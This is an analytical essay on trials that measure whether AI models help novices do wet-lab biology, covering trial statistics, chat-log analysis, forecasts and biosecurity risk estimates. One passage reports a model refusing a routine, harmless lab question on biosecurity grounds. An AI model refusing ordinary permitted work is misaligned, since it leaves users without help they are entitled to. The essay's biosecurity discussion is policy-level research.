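Hands-on trials are rare, and most have been very small or very short. In the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory with no wet-lab experience had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five, chosen at random, used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five used only the internet.

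On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. With groups of five, only a gap of four people or more would have been statistically significant. Those who failed could try again, and one more person in each group succeeded, bringing the totals to four of five with AI and two of five without, although the paper gives the second total as three. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so these rates don't show what novices could do without that help.

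The pilot was more useful for showing how a chatbot can mislead a beginner. While designing it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech, and it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. o1 seemed to avoid this mistake, but users said its long answers slowed them down.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the much larger trial that Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked on their devices.

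The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was whether a participant completed all three. The virus was harmless and could not replicate by itself. All participants had safety training, a four-hour introduction to chatbots and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

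The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 was available only for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI divided by the rate without it (the risk ratio) was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The table shows the results for each task, most of them from Active Site's own summary, alongside the rates the researchers assumed when they chose the trial's size.

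| Task | With AI | Internet only | Assumed, with AI | Assumed, internet only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 86% | 59% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 63% | 42% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | – | – |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 40% | 19% |

Cell culture shows the clearest sign of a benefit. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, and the interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points worse to 29 points better. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But the researchers tested only for a benefit and did not correct for testing several tasks, and leaving out people who attended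 fewer sessions partly undoes the random assignment.

People with AI also got further on tasks that they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. These results are not independent, because anyone who gets far into a task is counted at every earlier step, so a few strong participants can produce a lead at all of them. In a statistical model that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people advance was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

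The researchers added another model that pooled all five tasks because so few people had finished. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The estimate suggests a modest benefit, but the interval also includes no benefit.

### Why the trial could easily miss a doubling

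The number of people a trial needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where *p₁* is the success rate without AI and *p₂* is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. If AI doubles completion from 6.6% to 13.2%, then

n = 7.84 × (0.062 + 0.115) / 0.0044 ≈ 320 people per group

The trial had 76 participants in one arm and 77 in the other. By this test, it had about a 28% chance of detecting a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, using the one-sided test they had planned.

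The researchers sized the trial on the assumption that AI would raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is also roughly a doubling. With 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that. As the table shows, they were about right on how many people would manage cell culture without AI, but cloning and virus production were far harder than they had expected. Doubling a rate of 6.6% adds few successes, so detecting it takes nearly four times as many people as detecting a doubling from 18.8%.

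The Los Alamos researchers recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because this leaves plenty of room for AI to help. Active Site's core tasks met that standard, so a jump from almost nobody to half of the group completing them would be easy to detect, but a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

### What the trial rules out

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large advantage. If AI had raised completion fivefold, to 33%, about 25 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, but only four did. AI could still have doubled the completion rate or lowered it somewhat.

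Earlier trials found gains on computer-based tasks that were close to or above the upper limit of this range, 2.62. Anthropic's May 2025 planning trial reported a 2.53-fold uplift in the scores of written plans, and novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions showed a roughly 3.4-fold gain. The baselines differ, but these figures suggest that the gain in accuracy did not fully carry over to the laboratory.

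The result applies to novices working alone for up to 156 hours. It provides no estimate for trained biologists, or for people with many months to correct their mistakes. The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one process. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

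The researchers offer two explanations for why models that outscore experts on tests helped novices so little. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and they may not have used the models effectively. About 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, though those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

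Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. METR's software developers, by contrast, had continued to believe that AI saved them time when it was slowing them down. The laboratory novices were less easily misled, possibly because a failed experiment is easier to notice than a delay.

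### What the participants' chats revealed

The trial's result could mean that the novices were held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and struggle to write down, or that the models were not good enough yet. To find out more, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the chats and laboratory notebooks of people in the AI group. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, was a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, published on 6 November.

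They concentrated on molecular cloning because it starts with a purely computational step. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and which method to use. The original records suggested that this step had gone well, since 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as though most of the others had failed at the laboratory work.

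But many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used the notebooks to check what each person used in their last attempt. In that attempt, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a mistake that manual skill could not have fixed. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' errors may partly explain the low uplift. They treat 41% as an upper estimate of hands-on success, because people who chose the wrong approach might have failed in the laboratory anyway. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in general.

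Other evidence supports this account of the models. Hong and colleagues had already noted that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a senior researcher on the trial, saying that the models' answers "looked plausible but were wrong". In separate tests reported in December 2025, UK AISI found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a similar design task but struggled to complete the whole design.

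Better advice on this step might have doubled success at cloning. If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. But the effect on the main measure would have been limited, because only about 14 people with AI succeeded at virus production. Even if everyone had succeeded at cloning, no more than 14 of the 77 (18%) could have completed all three core tasks. That is 2.8 times the control group's rate, barely above the trial's upper limit. The maximum may be higher, since faster cloning would have left more time for virus production. Still, a large reversal would probably require models that help with more than one task.

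These counts cover only the AI group, so they help explain why people with AI failed, but not why they did no better than the control group, which faced the same choice without a model and succeeded slightly more often. Bad advice from the models may have cancelled out the help they gave elsewhere. This would fit the cloning task, where the AI group led at every step except the last.

The chats do weaken the case for relying on tacit knowledge as a safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that it is a poor safeguard in any case, because the simplest routes to harm need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument mixed support. More than half of the control group taught themselves cell culture from the internet, which many people had thought would require a mentor. But only 12% produced the virus, which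 Active Site describes as simpler to make than influenza.

### Would newer models help more?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better. Novices write many such questions, so the second improvement could matter as much as the first. The researchers expect that trials with newer models could show greater uplift.

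That seems likely, especially if novices tend to follow the advice they get. In Goh and colleagues' trial, physicians seemed to adopt few of GPT-4's correct suggestions. Many of the novices appear to have acted on a model's incorrect answers, having little knowledge of their own to check them against. If so, correcting the advice should improve novices' results more than physicians'.

There is also evidence that the newest models still lack some of what a struggling beginner needs. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. They scored each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose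 the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

A novice whose experiment has failed also has to decide what to try next, and probably can't supply the hint. But deciding where a research project should go is harder than getting a standard technique to work, and another laboratory might reasonably have chosen differently. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on the same day as the transcript analysis, describes a test closer to a beginner's needs. It introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine experiments, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in some areas but that the models still fall short in others.

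Neither benchmark tests a person using the model, and high scores on such tests have so far predicted uplift poorly. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that the best models were up to 90% ahead of human experts at helping to troubleshoot experiments. Active Site's researchers had chosen several of the models in their trial because those models were already strong on similar tests.

### The nearest candidates for a reversal

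The best candidate for a reversal comes from UK AISI's internal research. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes its finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to AI. This would be a reversal if novices without AI had done much worse on the same tasks. Success alone does not show that AI helped, since five people in Active Site's control group completed the core tasks without it. UK AISI wrote that it aimed to publish more of its research on how people use models in the wet lab. If those results show a clear benefit, the publication lag will depend on which date is used, because the claim appeared in December 2025, two months before the null finding it would reverse.

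The same report found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is another odds ratio, so the success rate rose by a smaller factor, although Transformer describes success as almost five times more likely. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, the AI group's rate would have been 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. UK AISI also checked in a laboratory that selected AI-generated protocols could work. That check tested the written instructions, not a novice's ability to carry them out, so the report's finding is evidence about planning rather than wet-lab work.

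Repeating Active Site's trial would be slow and fairly expensive. METR (2026) reports that the original cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but concludes that future trials could be faster. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 320 people in each group would cost about $8 million, which a large AI company or a government could afford. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its study as models change.

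*Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter, describes a cheaper way to test new models. Researchers would record in detail how participants use AI in one large trial, then turn the points where participants failed into benchmark tasks that could be rerun on every new model. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is close to a first example, because it identified a step where many participants failed and compared newer models' advice. This method can show that one cause of failure has gone, but not how many novices would then succeed, since they might fail at the next step.

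### How long the null has been open

The trial's null finding is therefore a censored case. By 6 December 2026, it had gone about nine and a half months since publication, and 15 months since the end of fieldwork, without being reversed. Nobody can give a useful minimum for the model lag, because no published trial has shown a model newer than those tested similarly failing to help novices. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025. The first model that would have produced a clear benefit could have come out in September 2025, or it might not exist yet.

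The starting date for the model lag is also debatable. Participants did more than two-thirds of their work before GPT-5 was available, so Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, may better represent what they used. Counting from its release would add about two and a half months to any eventual lag.

A later trial should count as evidence of better models only if its interval lies entirely above the original one. Suppose Active Site repeats its trial at the same size, and 6.6% of the control group again completes the core tasks. If about 20% of the AI group completes them, the difference will be statistically significant, but it could still reflect a benefit that the first trial missed. About 42% of the AI group would have to complete them for the new interval to lie entirely above the original upper limit of 2.62.

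## Can lags from digital domains be projected onto biological uplift?

The naive projection adds the one-to-three-year range from digital domains to the dates of the Active Site trial. Fieldwork ended on 22 August 2025, so a model that clearly helps novices in the laboratory would come out between August 2026 and August 2028. The end of fieldwork can stand in for the models' release date because the newest models in the trial came out that same month. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, so a trial demonstrating the benefit would appear between February 2027 and February 2029.

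By early December 2026, the first window had been open for about three and a half months and the second had not opened. The lack of a published reversal therefore isn't evidence against the projection yet. For now, we can only examine what it assumes:

- Null findings about people using AI reverse about as fast as null findings about AI working alone.
- Novices failed mainly because of problems that a better model can fix.
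- Help with single steps adds up to success at the whole task.
- Models improve at laboratory advice about as fast as they improve at programming and mathematics.
- Someone runs and publishes a suitable trial soon after a capable model appears.

The assumption about people using AI has weak support even outside biology. Most of the short lags in the record come from models working alone, while METR's null finding on experienced developers and the null finding on tailored political messages had no clear reversal by December 2026. The best support for the assumption comes from biology, where later models probably reversed the null finding on written plans and largely reversed the one on novices' accuracy, both within two years on the model clock. Those are only two cases, and neither involved laboratory work.

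### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

If novices failed because the models misled them, better models should help. The analysis of the participants' chats supports this, at least for DNA cloning.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argue more broadly that safety researchers should stop presuming that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. In their view, the know-how behind a technical project consists of separate elements, most of which a language model can put into words. Their main example is a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who taught himself difficult chemistry from the internet and built a bomb in 2011. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate. RAND published the final version in December 2025.

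The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can learn a lot without a mentor. It doesn't show that AI adds anything, because he had only the internet, like Active Site's control group. The case was also chosen because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many people with similar aims gave up. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry easily more complex than the cell culture and molecular biology needed to work with animal viruses. That is hard to reconcile with Active Site's trial, where only 16% of participants with AI completed the cloning task, despite having a fully equipped laboratory and newer models than the three that Brent and McKelvey questioned.

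One way to reconcile the two is that Brent and McKelvey could tell good answers from bad ones and knew what to ask next, neither of which a novice can do reliably. The models may therefore have been able to give accurate guidance well before most novices could get it from them. Later models handle badly written questions better, which would narrow that gap.

Olvera takes the opposite view in *Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship and that much of this skill is muscle and sense memory, which text does not contain. But most of Active Site's control group managed pipetting and cell culture without a mentor or a chatbot, so basic technique seems to be a weaker barrier than Olvera suggests.

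The disagreement shrinks once tacit knowledge is treated as several skills. Jia and colleagues arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Running a procedure in order and recognising common failures take weeks to months, adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. Active Site's participants had at most 156 hours, or about four full-time weeks, which was enough time to learn the quickest of these skills but left very little for the rest.

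This suggests that the lag will depend on the task. A lag like those in digital domains is plausible when the obstacle is a wrong design or a missing instruction. But when the obstacle is an undocumented failure at the bench, the model would have to replace years of experience, and no digital case in the record is a good guide to how long that takes. Models may still come to replace that experience. Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had already partly eroded tacit knowledge, and a chatbot that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment goes well beyond a search engine.

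### Do small gains multiply?

Compounding offers a more optimistic route to a reversal. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent steps, it makes success at all three

1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

A series of modest gains, each too small for a trial to detect, could produce a large one overall. The trial's pooled estimate for a typical task is 1.42.

But Hong and colleagues also used their statistical model to estimate the gain for the whole three-task sequence, which was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The gains did not compound, probably because the same few people tended to succeed at all three tasks. If success at each task had been independent of success at the others, the control group's success rates of 55%, 18% and 12% would imply that about 1% completed all three, but 6.6% did. Part of the difference arises because participants had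 to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, but even allowing for that, independence would imply only about 2%.

Suppose that, without the model, 7 of 100 novices would pass all three tasks and the other 93 would each fail at least two. A model that gets 20 of the 93 past one task they would otherwise fail raises that task's success rate by 20 percentage points, but doesn't increase the number of people who complete all three. For gains to multiply, the model has to help the same person on every task they would otherwise fail.

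Sceptics also multiply probabilities. Olvera calculates in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, has less than a 1% chance of success. AI might help with some steps, but the others would keep the odds extremely low. This is a good reason to doubt that a novice could finish a long project, but the calculation has the same weakness as the optimistic one. If some people are good at every step, their odds are much better than the average suggests.

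It also allows only one try at each step. Three independent tries would raise the chance of passing each step from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all seven from 0.8% to 39%. Active Site allowed as many attempts as people could make in eight weeks. Olvera answers that retrying is hard in biology because materials spoil, testing takes time, and someone who skips a test may not discover the failure until three steps later. Both points seem right, so the odds depend heavily on how much time and material a person has.

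When a task has a long chain of steps, AI can also greatly increase the chance of success while leaving it low. If AI raised three of Olvera's seven steps from 50% to 90%, the overall chance would rise nearly sixfold, from 0.8% to 4.6%, but more than 95% of attempts would still fail. A trial would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this uplift. Trials of long chains can therefore still produce null findings after a model has become much more helpful.

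### Slow experiments and scarce feedback

Biology lacks the quick, automatic checking that helped models improve at programming and mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) draws the same contrast, noting that progress in biology depends on experiments that take time and money. The automated laboratory it describes completed six rounds of experiments in six months, whereas a program can check a piece of code in seconds.

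Examples of good laboratory judgement are scarce as well. Reilly and colleagues built their benchmark from recorded decisions in real laboratories and had biologists verify all 20 tasks. OpenAI notes that older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Training mostly on published figures therefore gives a model few examples of the results that confuse a beginner.

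Slow feedback could make the lag much longer, perhaps closer to the eight years that the self-driving trend implies. Driving is the only task in METR's comparison that takes place in the physical world, though it differs from laboratory work.

The reply is that much of what novices need can be checked without an experiment. A program can verify whether a set of DNA pieces will join into the intended sequence, the step where models misled so many participants. Developers could train models on such problems as they do on code. This probably explains why the models' advice improved within a year. The reply is convincing for design and planning, but much less so for questions such as why a batch of cells died.

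Safeguards could also delay any real-world effect without delaying a reversal in a trial like Active Site's. A repeat of that trial, again without safety filters, would measure what a model can do rather than what the public can get from it. Stricter filters could leave ordinary users of a company's chatbot with less help even as the underlying model improves.

However, filters only apply to models that a company controls. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) compares models' answers to a routine question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Models with downloadable weights answered, and the best two answers scored 85%, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. The comparison used one harmless question and one expert judge, so it provides little evidence about dangerous requests, but it does show that a user refused by one model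 may still get an answer from another.

### What forecasters expected

Most of the informed people who forecast the trial's result got it wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

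| Group | Completing the core tasks, internet only | Completing the core tasks, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall medians imply that AI would more than double the success rate. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, but there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups could be partly luck. People who do something every day may forget how hard it is for a beginner. The projection could be wrong in the same way, because it also starts from evidence that models are good at biology and infers that novices will benefit.

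Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the results and forecast future repeats of the trial. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if the trial took place in 2026 and 11% if it took place in 2030. A rate of 11% would be about 1.7 times the original control group's 6.6%, well within the range consistent with the first trial's results. A new trial would need about 650 people per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the two rates. In effect, the median respondent expected no clear reversal before the projection's window ends in February 2029.

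This is the most direct evidence against the projection, but I wouldn't put much weight on it. The respondents had just learned that they had been too optimistic and may have overcorrected towards the one result they had. They also hadn't seen the later analysis of participants' chats, which gives a specific reason to expect more from newer models. Parry and colleagues themselves note that benchmark scores have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

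### How often anyone looks

When lag is measured by publication date, a null finding stands until someone tests for the capability and publishes a positive result. Suppose researchers run one laboratory trial a year and need six months to publish. A model released just after they choose the models for one trial will wait 12 months for the next trial and another six for the results. A reversal can therefore go unreported for up to 18 months, and for 12 months on average.

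Benchmark lags include very little of this delay. If a model that can help novices arrives between August 2026 and August 2028, as projected, yearly trial results showing this would be published between February 2027 and February 2030. The window for publication is therefore a year longer than the window for the model's arrival, even if models improve no faster or slower than projected.

In a METR post, Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, calls for running such trials every six months and using benchmarks in between. Righetti notes that four frontier models came out while the trial was running. That schedule would cut the longest delay to 12 months and the average to nine.

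Those figures assume that each trial detects the benefit if it exists. If a trial has power *w*, researchers will need 1/*w* trials on average, so

average delay = *P* + *T*/2 + *T* × (1/*w* − 1)

where *T* is the number of months between trials and *P* is the number of months needed to publish. For a doubling of the completion rate, *w* is about 28% at Active Site's size and 80% with 320 people per group. The table shows the average delay in each case, assuming that the benefit stays the same size and that nobody pools the trials.

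| Schedule | Very large benefit, any trial | Doubling, about 76 per group | Doubling, 320 per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One trial a year | 12 months | 43 months | 15 months |
| One trial every six months | 9 months | 24 months | 10 to 11 months |

If the benefit is modest, one large trial a year would find the reversal sooner than two small ones. It would also cost more, perhaps $8 million compared with $3.8 million at the original cost per person. Righetti says most of the cost is fixed, though, so the difference could be smaller. Righetti thinks the main shortage is of people who can run these trials well. Another option is a continuous trial that keeps recruiting participants and gives them new models as they come out.

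The delay matters less if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a trial finds a problem. Righetti's proposal assumes that developers can do this, but it doesn't work once people have downloaded the model's weights. Safeguards also take months to build, so Righetti recommends developing them before a trial shows they are necessary.

Even the yearly schedule looks optimistic. A trial that started on 1 January 2027 and took as long as Active Site's from first session to publication would report in late August 2027, 18 months after the original null finding. Any earlier reversal would have to come from a trial already under way or finished, such as the unpublished work at UK AISI.

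### Trained biologists as users

A reversal could also come from testing different people. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained users can ask precise questions and reject bad answers, which may be why AI has helped researchers in some recent demonstrations but has done little for novices. If so, experts will benefit from a given model before novices do, and policymakers who wait for novices to succeed will react late. Brent and McKelvey criticize existing tests for leaving out what AI adds for people who already have skills.

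Experts could just as well benefit less. The developers in METR's study slowed down most on the tasks they knew best, and a virologist may have little to learn from a chatbot about a standard procedure. How much an expert benefits probably depends on whether the work falls inside their speciality. A cell biologist who has never assembled DNA, for example, needs advice and has the judgement to use it.

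Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of trained biologists on the scale of Active Site's, so there is no null finding about them from which to measure a lag. Such a trial would be harder to run, since experts are busy and differ enormously from one another. To account for these differences, each expert could do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and serve as their own comparison. Half would start with AI and half without, which avoids the problem in Meta's hacking study, where everyone worked without the model first. Choosing tasks is harder. Righetti points out that success is easy to define for an established procedure but difficult for new research.

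If a trial like this found a clear benefit, that would be important, but it would not reverse the null finding about novices. Counting it as a reversal would mean changing the type of user and then attributing the difference in results to the model.

### AI directing an automated laboratory

The other route removes most of the hands-on work. In the project OpenAI announced on 5 February 2026, GPT-5 designed batches of experiments for a robotic laboratory in Boston run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Robots carried them out and returned the data, and the model planned the next batch. The goal was to make a standard fluorescent protein more cheaply, using a mixture of cell components instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report a cost of $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. They count 29,527 different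 mixtures over six rounds, while OpenAI gave a figure of more than 36,000 in its announcement.

GPT-5 was also one of the models in the Active Site trial, so if the Ginkgo result counted as a reversal, the model lag would be zero and the publication lag would be minus 13 days. The switch from chatbots to agents in cybersecurity caused the same kind of confusion.

There are good reasons not to count this project. The task was to improve a mixture that already worked, and no novices took part. The project also had no comparison group using the same robots without GPT-5, so it did not measure uplift. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people chose the problem, the objective and the limits on what the model could try. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper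 describing the record it was trying to beat. The team had also just improved the DNA template and the cell extract, so the model's share of that improvement is unknown.

People still prepared and loaded the materials, and OpenAI says some of the work needed experienced operators. In Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), two of Ginkgo's founders also stress that humans have to supply the right questions and constraints.

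Even so, automation weakens the argument that hands-on skill will keep the lag long. The novices struggled partly because they had to do everything themselves, and a robot can pipette accurately without weeks of practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate biological software and laboratory automation, which could open new ways for people to gain biological capabilities. Automated laboratories also produce the experimental feedback that developers lack, though so far this project covers only one protein in one system.

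When a robotic laboratory does the experiments, access becomes the main barrier. The company that owns the laboratory decides whose experiments to run, whereas nobody can supervise a person with a downloaded model and their own bench. It is therefore sensible to measure the lag for automated laboratories separately. That measurement would have to start from a null finding in a study where people with little training tried to get a robotic laboratory to complete a defined harmless task, with and without AI.

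### Laboratory uplift and the chance of an attack

Even a clear reversal in the laboratory would not show that an attack had become likely. Very few people would attempt one, and unlike Active Site's participants, they would need to obtain supplies, maintain equipment without outside help and avoid detection.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how much laboratory uplift would raise the risk of an epidemic caused by an individual or a very small group. Its model multiplies quantities including the number of people with each level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. If AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them produce satisfactory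 attack plans, the estimated annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%.

Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with overlapping 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower medians, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Most of the inputs are judgements because attacks of this kind are too rare to provide much data. Laboratory uplift alone does not produce the increase in the model, which also assumes better planning and a higher share of people who try.

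The respondents in Parry and colleagues' survey expected a smaller effect. They estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 0.7% under a hypothetical 2026 trial in which 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of the control group. The fivefold uplift only about doubled the estimated risk, perhaps because accidents and attacks by skilled people would not depend on what novices can do.

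The increase is not negligible under either estimate. Righetti's figures correspond to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, nearly all of them from a small chance of a catastrophe. A government might reasonably act on a risk of that size before any trial reverses the null finding. It might also decide that controls on materials or better disease surveillance would do more than another safeguard on a chatbot.
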